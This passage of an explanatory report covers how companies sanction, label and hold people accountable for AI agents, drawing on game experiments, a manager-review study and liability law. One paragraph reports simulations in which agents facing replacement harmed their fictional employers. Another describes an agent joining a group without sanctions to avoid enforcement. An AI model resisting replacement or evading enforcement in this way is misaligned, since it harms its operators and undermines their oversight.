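In a public-goods game, each player gets some tokens and decides how many to put into a shared pot. The pot grows and the players split it equally, so the group does best if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping everything. Some versions add a punishment stage, in which players can pay to take tokens from each other. People contribute much more when the game includes this stage. In the human experiments that *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) uses as a benchmark, the average contribution in the final round was 3.0 tokens out of 20 without punishment and 15.2 with it.

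Teo, an independent researcher, ran the same kind of game with Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models, in six sizes. Four agents played for ten rounds, and each could pay one token to take three from another. The option to punish did not raise contributions at any model size. Contributions in the final round were between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens lower than in games without it.

The penalties often fell on the wrong agents, so these results do not establish that the models ignored penalties. In three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment, and an agent that responded perfectly to such treatment would contribute less. The largest model tended to punish low contributors, as people usually do, yet its contributions also fell, by half a token. Teo's software recorded any reply it could not read as a decision not to punish, so the agents may have punished each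 other more often than the figures show. The paper is a working draft, and Teo thinks others should try to replicate the finding about who got punished.

Teo tested whether the name of a sanction matters by calling it a punishment, a deduction, a fee or simply points while keeping its cost the same. No label consistently raised or lowered contributions. On this evidence, companies that word their warnings to agents sternly gain no reliable benefit from doing so.

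An earlier study, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), found high contributions with hardly any punishment. Its games ran between January and March 2025, with seven agents and 15 rounds. In each round an agent could join a group that allowed rewards and punishments or one that did not. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens out of 20 on average. People in a comparable experiment contributed 18.3, but they punished each other 1.66 times for every reward. No model punished more often than it rewarded, and GPT-4o almost never punished. The agents may have contributed because punishment was possible, but the punishments they imposed cannot account for much of what they contributed.

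OpenAI's early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did worse on the whole. The agents built on o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens on average and joined the group with sanctions only 28 per cent of the time. One agent said it contributed nothing because the group without sanctions had no way to enforce cooperation. Such explanations may not match what produced the choice, but this one describes an agent that responds to sanctions by joining the group that has none. A company's invoice agent could not do this, because the company decides where it works. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents.

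Researchers can also inadvertently build the response to punishment into an experiment. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) simulated groups of diners who split the bill and could order a cheap or an expensive meal. They found that punishment reinforced cooperation. But they had given each agent one of four strategies in its prompt, including one to order selfishly until punished and cooperate from then on. An agent with that strategy is following its instructions when it responds to punishment.

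### Threats in the prompt

Some users simply threaten the model. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in May 2025 that "models tend to do better if you threaten them", according to Search Engine Journal. At the Wharton School, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested this claim in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, along with the popular idea of offering the model a tip. Neither had a meaningful effect on overall scores in difficult academic tests. Results on individual questions varied widely, with gains of up to 36 per cent on some, but the researchers found no reliable way to predict which questions would benefit.

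The Wharton result is weaker evidence about discipline than it seems, because a model that gets a physics question wrong usually lacks the answer, and a threat won't help with that. The invoice agent had the ledger rule in its instructions and access to the ledger, so it could have followed the rule. A fair test would compare how often agents follow a rule they are able to follow, with and without a threat. The Wharton result does show that a threat working once, or on one task, is poor evidence that it will work on the next.

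The threat closest to dismissal is replacement. In 2025 Anthropic published simulations in which agents built on various developers' models worked for fictional companies. Some agents learned that the company planned to replace them, and some had goals that conflicted with the company's. In both situations, agents sometimes harmed the company. Anthropic had designed the scenarios to leave few harmless options, so the results don't show how often this would happen in an ordinary office. But they give some support to the worry that an agent with something to lose may resist or hide what it does instead of complying. A manager has no good reason to write "you will be shut down if you do this again" into an agent's instructions when they could write "check the ledger after every time-out" instead.

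### What it means for an agent to respond

AI agents, like people, often apologise when reprimanded. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) examined the value of such apologies using the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. One prompt told an agent how the last round had gone and asked whether it wanted to apologise. A second prompt asked for its next move.

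After defecting against a partner who had cooperated, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 went on to cooperate in about 73 per cent of cases when they had apologised and 41 per cent when they had not. Mistral Large 3 showed the opposite pattern after both players had defected, cooperating in about 49 per cent of cases with an apology and 94 per cent without one. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always apologised after defecting and nearly always cooperated next, so there was little to compare. These are only associations, because the agents chose when to apologise. A manager who takes an agent's apology as a sign that it will do better is relying on a signal that varies greatly between models.

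The study's method is even more useful here than its results. Ufeoshi and colleagues invented the earlier rounds and described them in the prompt, and the descriptions changed what the agents did. After defecting, Claude Opus 4.8 apologised about 70 per cent of the time when told that both players had apologised in the previous round, and 23 per cent when told that only Claude had. The second prompt also restated the situation, because the researchers did not want to rely on the model carrying it over from the first.

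The same is true of the fines in the Cournot market. Nobody retrained the models between rounds. In each round the model received a new prompt containing the market history, its own saved notes and the latest notice, and any fine appeared as figures in that text. A fine could affect an agent's later output only through the prompt, so it would have had no further effect if the next prompt had left out the history, the notes and the notice. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest that developers might use records of sanctions to train models, which could make the change last, though few deployers could do this themselves.

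An agent can respond measurably to a penalty, but the response may disappear in a new session that starts without the same text. The agent's next output also doesn't depend on whether the penalty actually happened. If the prompt stated that the company had deducted £4,800 from the invoice agent's fund, the model would receive the same input whether or not the fund existed. Without setting up a fund, the company can test whether mentioning a fine works better than a plain reminder to check the ledger by giving the agent each version in a few hundred simulated time-outs.

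## What changes when managers treat an AI agent as an employee

Some companies give their AI agents a name, a job description, targets, performance reviews and a place on the organisation chart. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) quote an executive at a logistics company who calls the firm's agent, "Orion", a peer on the team. They define an AI employee as an agent that an organisation has given a standard, formal role, for example with its own tasks, access to data or some authority to act. It often uses the same technology as an agent that one person operates.

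Their worked example resembles the invoice agent. A finance department calls its agent Heath Ledger, puts it on the team's workflow chart and reviews its performance every month. The agent matches invoices to purchase orders and schedules routine invoices for the next payment run, but a human manager has to approve the payments before they go out.

The American bank BNY has "digital employees". Its chief information officer, Leigh-Ann Russell, says in *Your AI agent can be a teammate* (Ferrazzi and Smith, 2026) that the bank launched the first in 2025, monitors them as rigorously as its other technology and leaves accountability with people. The software company Lattice had gone further in July 2024, when it announced official employee records for AI workers. It planned to onboard and train them, set them goals and manage them like human staff, according to Every's *What happens when AI joins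 the org chart*. *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the public reacted badly, partly because Lattice had laid off 15 per cent of its human employees, and that the company withdrew some of the AI workers' "rights".

Wiles and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Thirty-one per cent said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23 per cent said their company lists AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart. The researchers recruited the managers through a professional expert network, so these figures don't measure how common either practice is among all companies. Large firms are over-represented among those with agents on their charts.

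### The case for onboarding an agent

In *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents* (Harvard Business Review, 2026), Fuller argues that companies miss much of AI's value because they haven't reorganised work around it. He recommends treating agents more like employees, with defined roles, clear boundaries, explicit accountability and regular evaluation. This forces leaders to decide which work to give to people and which to machines. He also expects employees to accept an agent more readily if the company introduces it gradually, to fix a practical annoyance they already have. People stay responsible for oversight and risk throughout.

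Much of this is sensible for any new system, and hardly any of it requires the word "employee". An accounts department could write down what its invoice agent may do, test it for a month and check its results every quarter while calling it "the invoice software". Wiles and colleagues tested a separate question, whether the word itself does any harm.

### The experiment

About a week after the survey, the researchers invited the same managers to review five documents in 20 minutes. Finance managers got budget documents and human resources managers got job descriptions, all with planted errors. The analysis covers the 813 of 857 participants who passed an attention check.

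Each manager read one of three introductions, assigned at random. In the first, the manager had used an AI tool to draft the documents. In the second, the drafts came from "ALEX-3", an AI employee. In the third, they came from "Alex", a human employee. The documents were identical, so any difference in the reviews should come from the introductions.

However, the introductions differed in more than the label. Managers in the tool group read that they had "recently started using" the tool, whereas ALEX-3 was introduced as a direct report of six months who appeared on the department's organisation chart. A manager might check a system less closely after six months than when it is new, whatever it is called. The human Alex had also been on the team for six months, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

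The main measure of review quality was the F1 score, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of a manager's flags that mark real errors, and recall is the share of the real errors that the manager flags. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Suppose the documents contain 20 errors, and a manager flags 12 passages, of which eight are errors. Precision is 0.67, recall is 0.40 and F1 is 0.50. Someone who flags every line gets perfect recall but poor precision, and therefore a low F1.

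The managers also decided twice whether to ask for another reviewer. The first decision had no effect on their reward tickets, and nearly all of them said yes. The researchers had expected this, so they had planned a second decision that did affect the tickets. Managers who asked for a review this time gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Each manager then divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system, the organisation's leadership and anyone else.

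### What the label changed, and for whom

Across all 813 managers, Wiles and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of the AI employee label on any main outcome. Average F1 was about 0.48 whichever introduction the managers read. The share of accountability that managers assigned to the AI rose by three points, but this was significant only at the looser 10 per cent level.

The effects appeared among managers who had said in the survey that their company already lists AI agents on a chart.

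| Outcome | All managers: change with "AI employee" instead of "AI tool" | Firms with agents on charts: level with "AI tool" | Firms with agents on charts: change with "AI employee" | Approximate 95% range for that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review accuracy (F1 × 100) | under 1 point | 44 | −7 | −13 to just below 0 |
| Asked for another review, with tickets at stake (%) | +2 | 50 | +22 | +8 to +36 |
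| Accountability assigned to oneself (of 100) | −1.5 | 51 | −9 | −18 to −1 |
| Accountability assigned to the AI (of 100) | +3 | 19 | +8 | +2 to +15 |

The ranges in the last column are rough calculations from the standard errors in the draft. They are wide because the subgroup is small. If 23 per cent of each group of 261 to 278 managers came from such firms, about 60 of these managers saw each introduction. The accuracy figures are based on about 55 per introduction, because 100 participants submitted no reviewed documents. The 22-point rise in requests for review is about 13 people out of 60.

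The evidence that these managers responded differently from the rest is weaker still. The difference is significant at the 1 per cent level for requests for review, at 5 per cent for accuracy and only at 10 per cent for the two accountability measures. Running four tests also raises the chance of a false positive. If the usual 5 per cent threshold were divided equally among them, only the result on requests for review would remain significant.

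The public record does not show whether the researchers chose this subgroup before they saw the data. *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), the trial's entry in a public registry, lists the outcomes and a planned size of about 260 managers per group. The public part of the entry does not mention organisation charts, and the full analysis plan is not public. In the researchers' favour, they asked about the charts before the experiment, and they give a reason to expect the split. A manager whose company has never listed an agent on a chart may dismiss "AI employee" as empty talk, while one who sees agents on the chart every day may take it seriously. Daily use of AI, working in the technology industry and company size did not reproduce the whole pattern.

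Companies choose whether to put agents on their organisation charts, though, and those that do may differ from others in ways the researchers didn't measure. The experiment can show that the label affected managers in these companies, but not that adding an agent to the chart would make managers elsewhere less careful.

The human employee group helps to rule out the simpler explanation that people check a subordinate's work less than their own. In firms with agents on their organisation charts, accuracy did not fall when managers believed Alex was human. Wiles and colleagues conclude that managers treat an AI employee differently from both a tool and a human subordinate. HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* overstates the finding when it reports that only the human's work got careful scrutiny. On average, managers reviewed the human's work no more accurately than the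 tool's.

### Where "18 per cent fewer errors" comes from

Many readers will know this experiment from a figure reported by O'Donnell (2026) in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*: people caught 18 per cent fewer errors when the work supposedly came from an AI employee. Ferrazzi and Smith repeat the figure, but neither article mentions that the effect was found only in a subgroup.

The 18 per cent figure comes from the researchers' own Harvard Business Review article, *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, which Insights@Questrom, a Boston University site, dates to 6 May 2026. Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which employs several of the researchers, summarises the article by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues as finding that managers identified 18 per cent fewer errors in a study of more than 1,200 managers. The summary also gives the changes in accountability as nine and eight points,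 which match the subgroup in the March draft. The 18 per cent therefore almost certainly describes that subgroup too, about 120 people across the two groups compared, rather than all 1,200 or more respondents.

The March draft gives a fall of 16 per cent, based on a seven-point drop in F1 from 0.44. F1 also counts false alarms, so this is not quite a fall in errors caught. Recall is a closer measure of that, and it fell by 7.1 points from 37 per cent, a relative drop of 19 per cent. A slightly revised analysis of recall could easily produce 18 per cent. If the documents had contained 100 errors, these managers would have caught about 37 from an AI tool and about 30 from an AI employee.

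The March draft is marked "preliminary" and seems to misdate the survey and experiment. It places both in January 2025, but Bedard registered the trial on 6 January 2026, with the experiment due to run from 9 to 16 January. The university's ethics exemption dates from December 2025, so 2026 is almost certainly right. HRD describes a July 2026 version with a new subtitle, *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*. That version still puts the fall at about 16 per cent and finds it only among the 23 per cent of managers whose firms list agents on their charts.

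Rogelberg also reports in the press that managers in the AI employee group were more worried about losing their roles and had less trust in how their companies would use AI. But in the March draft, the label had no significant effect on worry about job security. The link to insecurity and distrust comes from the survey, where managers whose leaders talk about AI as a teammate reported more of both. Those leaders may have caused the worry, or they may work at companies that are automating more jobs.

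### Felt responsibility and enforceable responsibility

At firms that list AI agents on their org charts, managers reviewing an AI's drafts assigned it 19 of 100 accountability points when it was presented as a tool and about 27 when it was presented as an employee called ALEX-3. But a company can't discipline or fire an AI. Wiles and colleagues call this an accountability wedge, a gap between whom people see as responsible and whom the organisation can hold responsible. Some gap existed even when managers thought they had used a tool, and the employee label widened it.

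Managers who reviewed the human Alex's drafts also divided the blame. Across the whole sample, they assigned 56 points to themselves and 35 to their team, which presumably includes Alex. This is less of a problem because the company can ask Alex to explain the errors and can warn Alex if they continue.

One manager the researchers interviewed recognised that nobody would penalise an AI or withhold its bonus, but still concluded that "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that another manager's company has an agent named Kevin, and that when something goes wrong, staff ask why Kevin made a mistake. The question sounds like the start of a disciplinary investigation, but the people who chose Kevin's instructions and approved the output have to answer it, because Kevin can't.

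Wiles explained the mechanism to HRD using the example of a spreadsheet. People who make a mistake in a spreadsheet usually blame themselves, but if they started calling it Steve, they might come to think Steve had made the mistake. Her paper draws on the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over the decision. A manager who approves a draft without reading it closely keeps formal authority but gives real authority to whatever produced the draft.

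This matters for discipline because sanctions can still deter the manager. If the head of accounts expects to answer for a duplicate payment, she has a reason to check the ledger before approving a batch. If she thinks of the payment as ALEX-3's mistake, the same disciplinary policy gives her less reason to check, and she may be surprised when the company applies it to her. The experiment is consistent with this account, since accuracy and the sense of responsibility fell in the same group of managers, but Wiles and colleagues did not establish that one fall caused the other.

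The rise in requests for another review can be interpreted in more than one way. Kropp, one of the researchers, told Rogelberg that managers were passing the buck and making work for colleagues. But managers who had caught fewer than half of the errors earned tickets by asking for another review, and most of these managers had caught fewer than half. The researchers also measured how often a manager's decision to ask matched their performance. In firms with agents on their charts, the AI employee label raised this match by about 17 points. So many of the extra requests came from managers who needed a second reviewer. They had done a worse job but, on this measure, were better at judging when to ask for help. A company would still rather they had caught the errors the first time, particularly if the second reviewer also assumes that somebody else is checking.

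Even managers in the tool group caught only about 41 per cent of the planted errors within the time limit, so human approval can be a weak control whatever a company calls its agent.

### Keeping the habits without the label

The experiment tested a label and the short story that came with it. No managers received a written standard for the agent's work, the results of a trial period or a record of past reviews, so the findings don't count against Fuller's main proposals. They bear most directly on his expectation that treating agents like employees improves adoption. The label did not make managers keener to adopt AI tools, but about 89 per cent of the tool group already wanted to, which left little room for an increase. It did make managers more comfortable with the idea of managing an AI employee, by 11 points from 58 per cent.

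Management habits work differently with an agent, so a company should know what it wants from each habit. The clerk's job description is part of what she has agreed to do, whereas the invoice agent's written role is a specification that people use mainly to test the agent. It might require the agent to match each invoice to a purchase order, check the ledger after every time-out, and refer anything unclear to the clerk.

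A trial period lets a manager see how the clerk works before keeping her on. The company can test the invoice agent similarly by having it prepare payments for a month while the clerk makes them. But the bank's system may not time out that month, so the company should also simulate time-outs. The clerk is still the same person after her probation, but the provider may replace the model behind the agent, and the company then needs to repeat the test.

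Performance reviews also need a different audience. A clerk can act on criticism herself, but a poor rating for an agent achieves nothing until it reaches someone who can change the agent's instructions or access. i4cp's *Onboard an AI Agent Like an Intern* recommends giving every agent a manager who is responsible for its outcomes, and holding quarterly reviews that cover permissions and training data as well as performance. These practices are closer to maintaining a system than to supervising an intern.

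"Teammate" is also too vague to tell a manager how closely to supervise an agent. Ferrazzi and Smith, who want to keep the word, found that people approach agents as tools, interns, service providers, teammates or experts, and argue that the right approach depends on the task. An invoice agent might need little supervision when it reads amounts from a standard form, but close supervision when a supplier asks to change its bank details.

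Kropp advises companies to plan for how people's behaviour will change if they name agents or put them on organisation charts, but does not advise against doing either. A chart could even help if it listed each agent under the person who answers for it, such as "invoice agent (owner: head of accounts)". Wiles and colleagues recommend pairing each agent with an accountable person, setting minimum standards of review for high-stakes decisions, and making sure that a second review adds to the first instead of replacing it. Their experiment did not test these arrangements, so it is still unknown whether a named owner would restore the checking that the "employee" label seems to reduce. BNY uses the label and keeps accountability with its people, so it would be a good place to test this.

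## Who answers when an AI agent causes harm

An employee at a large American retailer used AI to automate customer emails. A mistake in the instructions led the AI to send false refund and cancellation notices to more than 18,000 people in under six hours. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* attributes the story to Leeron Walter, a vice president at Teramind, which sells employee-monitoring software.

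Asking who is responsible for those emails could mean who compensates any customers who lost money, who explains the episode to a regulator, or which employee the retailer may fairly discipline. The answers can differ, since a company may owe its customers money even when no employee deserves a warning.

### Who compensates the injured party

If a clerk carelessly harms someone in the course of her work, her employer usually has to pay, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Lawyers in common-law countries such as England, Canada and the United States call this vicarious liability, which means that one person is liable for a wrong another person committed.

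An AI agent can't commit that first wrong because it is not a legal person, so it can't owe or breach a duty of care. It is not an employee either. The injured party therefore needs another basis for a claim against the company, and the simplest is a contract. Suppose the invoice agent accepts new bank details from a fraudster's email and sends him £4,800 that the company owes to a real supplier. The company will normally still owe the supplier that money, and the supplier doesn't have to prove that anybody was careless.

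An injured person who has no contract with the company usually tries to show that the company itself was negligent in choosing the agent, connecting it to other systems or failing to test it. This can be harder than suing over a clerk's mistake, where the clerk's own carelessness is enough to make the company liable. A company that tested its agent thoroughly may have a good defence even though the agent hurt someone. That possibility is the main argument for extending employer liability to software by analogy.

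The best-known attempt by a company to shift responsibility to its software failed in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, on the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, and Moffatt saved a screenshot. The reply also linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not accept such requests after travel.

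Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the reduction within a week. In February 2023, after months of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

The airline argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot". It did not explain why. The argument would have been odd even if a human call-centre worker had given the information, since employers are ordinarily liable for what their staff carelessly tell customers. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took the airline to be implying that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable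 submission". He considered the chatbot just part of the website and thought it made no difference whether the wrong information came from a chatbot or a static page.

Rivers then applied the ordinary test for negligent misrepresentation. He found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was misleading, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. He reasoned that customers should not have to check one part of a company's website against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. His reasoning does not depend on vicarious liability, because he found that the airline itself had been careless.

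The decision is more famous than its legal weight justifies. Alexander Holburn's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal* explains that the tribunal is an online body that resolves certain claims of up to C$5,000. Its decisions do not bind the courts. Moffatt had no lawyer, and the airline did not explain how its chatbot worked or produce the contract terms it relied on. The case also involved a chatbot that only gave information, whereas an AI agent might have issued the refund.

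Another difficulty, raised in the National Law Review, is whether an agent that writes to staff from a company email address could bind the company to a promise, such as a period of leave, as a human representative could. *Moffatt* doesn't settle this, because Rivers compensated a customer for being misled and did not treat the chatbot's reply as a contract.

California has dealt with the "separate entity" argument by statute. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not argue in a civil case that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". AB 316, which added this section, took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It creates no new right to compensation. Claimants still have to prove their case, for example under California's general duty to take ordinary care, and defendants can still bring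 evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

The hard cases will probably concern foreseeability. A company barred from arguing that the agent acted by itself can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, and courts will have to decide when the second argument is only the first one reworded. A company would struggle to argue that a duplicate payment after a time-out was unforeseeable, since simulating one time-out might have revealed the problem. It could more easily make that argument about an unusual sequence of actions across several systems.

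The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, but only for certain kinds of harm. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must bring it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that go on the market or into service after that date. The 1985 directive still covers earlier products.

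An injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person may only need to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. Both rules should help people who have no access to an AI system's records.

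Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data they don't use professionally. Purely financial loss is not covered, so the directive would not have helped Moffatt and would not help an unpaid supplier. It could help a tenant whose furniture burns because a defective agent overheated the building.

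The tenant's claim would normally be against the agent's provider. A deployer takes on the manufacturer's liability if it substantially modifies the product outside the original manufacturer's control. Otherwise, national contract and negligence law governs the deployer's liability. Insurance or capital set aside to cover an agent can help pay these claims, but it doesn't determine who owes the money.

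### Who answers to a regulator

A regulator can investigate a company even if no injured party has complained. The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) places its duties on organisations and defines a deployer as a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. An employee who operates an agent on the company's behalf is not the deployer, so the company has to answer to the regulator.

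Article 26 of the Act lists what deployers must do, but it applies only to high-risk systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products, such as machinery. The rest have sensitive uses listed in an annex, including recruitment, the evaluation of workers, and credit scoring of individuals. Some systems in those areas are not classed as high-risk because they do only narrow procedural tasks, but this exception does not cover systems that profile people. Paying invoices is not a listed use, but Article 26 would usually apply if a company used an agent to screen job applicants or rate its clerks' performance.

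The company would then have to follow the provider's instructions for using the system and assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support to oversee it. It would have to monitor the system and, as far as it controls the input data, make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. Before using the system at work, it would have to inform the affected workers and their representatives. Job applicants would also have a right to know that the system was helping to make decisions about them.

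Suppose the recruitment agent starts rejecting nearly every applicant over 50. If the company has reason to think that using the agent as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. If it identifies a serious incident, which can include a breach of the laws protecting fundamental rights, it must report that immediately, first to the provider. It must also cooperate with the authorities and keep the system's logs. A company that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms.

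Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company that changes the intended purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider, which are much heavier than a deployer's. A manager could cause this without buying new software, by telling a general-purpose office assistant to rank job applicants.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the annex. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028.

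Companies already answer to other regulators under older rules. Kruger, in *When Your Employee Is the AI*, imagines an accounts-payable agent that pays a recipient on the sanctions list of OFAC, the US Treasury office that enforces economic sanctions. The payment is within the agent's authorised limit, and no human approved it. OFAC can impose civil penalties without showing that anyone knew of the breach, so the company could be penalised even though the agent acted alone. Kruger observes that regulators and courts are starting to agree that a human is accountable, but are much less sure which one. If they penalise only the company, it still has to decide whether anyone on its staff did something wrong.

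### Whom managers would blame

Managers disagree about who should answer when an AI agent causes harm. Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026) presents an annual survey by the Wharton School and GBK Collective, a research firm. This year's sample was 1,416 leaders and employees at large American companies, according to Business Wire's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026). More than 1,000 were business leaders. Entrepreneur reports that about a quarter of respondents said the employee using an AI agent should answer for its consequential mistakes, another quarter chose that employee's manager, and a similar share chose the company's risk team. About 10 per cent chose the vendor, and roughly as many were unsure.

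Part of this disagreement may come from different understandings of the word "responsible". Someone thinking of compensation could reasonably name the vendor, while someone thinking of a disciplinary hearing would probably name a colleague. The right answer also depends on facts that a general question leaves out, such as who set the agent's limits. But many companies seem not to have decided who is accountable. Jeremy Korst, who co-led the study, told Bloomberg that when he asks senior leaders about this, they most often say they had never considered it, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, a Vietnamese news report.

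Workers are even less certain. In an Asana survey reported by Startups Magazine, 20 per cent blamed the end user, 18 per cent the IT team and 9 per cent the agent's creator, while 39 per cent said no one was responsible or did not know whom to blame. Asana sells software for managing work, so it has a commercial interest in finding a gap in accountability, but its result is consistent with Wharton's.

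Professional advice is divided too. According to the National Law Review, responsibility falls on the employee who assigned the agent the task, even if the agent has a human name or sits above that employee on the organisation chart. This rule is easy to understand, gives the person closest to the work a reason to check it, and prevents the excuse that the agent did it.

Donna Wilczek, chief product and technology officer at the invoicing software company Basware, takes the opposite view in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*: "Accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake." In her view, an executive who approves an agent's role answers for the design of that role, and an employee who reviews one exception answers only for the decision they are actually able to make.

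Wilczek's view fits the duplicate payment better than the National Law Review's rule, which can be too harsh on users. The clerk who started the agent did not decide how it would handle a time-out, and she may have had no way to find out. But holding the owner of the process responsible can be too lenient on users. A clerk who types "pay everything in this folder" without opening the folder has made her own mistake, even if somebody else designed the software badly. Each view works for the part of the outcome controlled by the person it holds responsible.

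### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people blame a failure on a human who had limited control over an automated system. She named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technological system.

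One of her cases is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light on the control panel went out when the system sent the signal to close the valve, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. Misled by this and other readings, they reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, and much of the early blame fell on them. The invoice agent's time-out message is misleading in a similar way, because it looks like a failed payment.

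Research on blame suggests the same pattern may hold with AI. Accounting Today's *Who is ultimately responsible for an organization's AI* describes a study of morally serious mistakes where responsibility was shared and unclear. People assigned more responsibility to a human working with an AI than to a human working with another human. Another study found that people blame the human more if the system has a manual mode, because the human could in theory have taken over. Wiles and colleagues found that some managers shifted blame towards the AI when it was labelled an "employee", so the direction can vary with how a company presents its agent. Either way, how much blame a person receives is a poor measure of how much control they had.

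An approval step can create a moral crumple zone by design. Báo Hà Tĩnh reports that in the Wharton survey, 48 per cent of managers let AI carry out work only after a person has approved it, and 17 per cent let it act autonomously with monitoring or spot checks. So at many companies, a person will have approved the AI's work shortly before it causes harm. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘The amazement is kind of wearing off a little bit’* that Korst asked whether such reviewers really check AI's work or at some point simply sign off.

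Wilczek told ITPro that people who face a long queue with little explanation will "just click through", and then take the blame for a decision the system had effectively already made. Daria Hvizdalova of the automation company Make suggests that if people approve 99 per cent of what an AI proposes, the company probably has a rubber stamp. A high approval rate could also mean that the agent is usually right. A company could tell the difference by adding deliberate errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

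Senior people can also be blamed for failures they had little control over. Workato, which sells software for controlling AI agents, commissioned a survey of 1,001 American IT decision-makers at vice-president level or above in May 2026. According to Estado de Minas' *Executivos de TI esperam responder por falhas de agentes de IA* (2026), a Brazilian news report, three in four expected IT leadership to be held responsible if an agent broke company policy, exposed data or harmed a customer. Nearly a quarter thought they would have to resign or step aside after a serious public incident. Yet six in ten agreed that IT had never formally approved most of the agents in use at their companies. Workato benefits from this anxiety, but the position it describes is plainly unfair, because executives can't stop agents they don't know about.

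### The accountable owner

The usual remedy is to name an accountable owner in advance, a person who answers for the AI agent. "If nobody's name is on it, it shouldn't be running," Hvizdalova told ITPro. ITPro adds that the owner needs the authority to change the workflow or suspend it when there is evidence of a problem. An owner without that authority would take the blame for harm they had no power to stop.

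The head of accounts is the obvious owner for the invoice agent. She understands what a duplicate payment costs and can send the work back to the clerks if she turns the agent off. An engineer may know the software better but can't judge whether the department can manage without it on the last day of the month. The head of accounts would need to know which systems the agent can reach, receive reports of its errors and have somebody technical to make the changes she asks for. She would also need a deputy, because the agent can keep paying invoices while she is on holiday. If she leaves the company, the agent needs a new owner before her last day.

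In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Agentic AI at Scale*, 69 per cent of an international panel of experts agreed that holding agents accountable requires new approaches to management. A quarter disagreed, warning that treating AI as exceptional could distract from holding people and organisations accountable. The accountable owner is an old idea, which fits the minority's view. But the majority has a point about how explicit the owner's instructions must be. A manager can leave much to an experienced clerk's judgement, but an agent needs written limits on what it may decide and when it must refer a case to a person.

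Answering for an agent is different from being at fault for everything it does. The head of accounts should always have to explain an agent's duplicate payment and say what she will change, as Bovens's definition of accountability requires. Whether she also deserves a warning depends on what she did. If owners were automatically blamed for whatever their agents did, sensible people would refuse the role.

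### When it is fair to discipline someone

A company can decide whether to discipline somebody for harm involving an agent by asking:

- Did the person know what their duty was?
- Did they have the information and the time to carry it out?
- Did they have the power to stop the agent or prevent the action?

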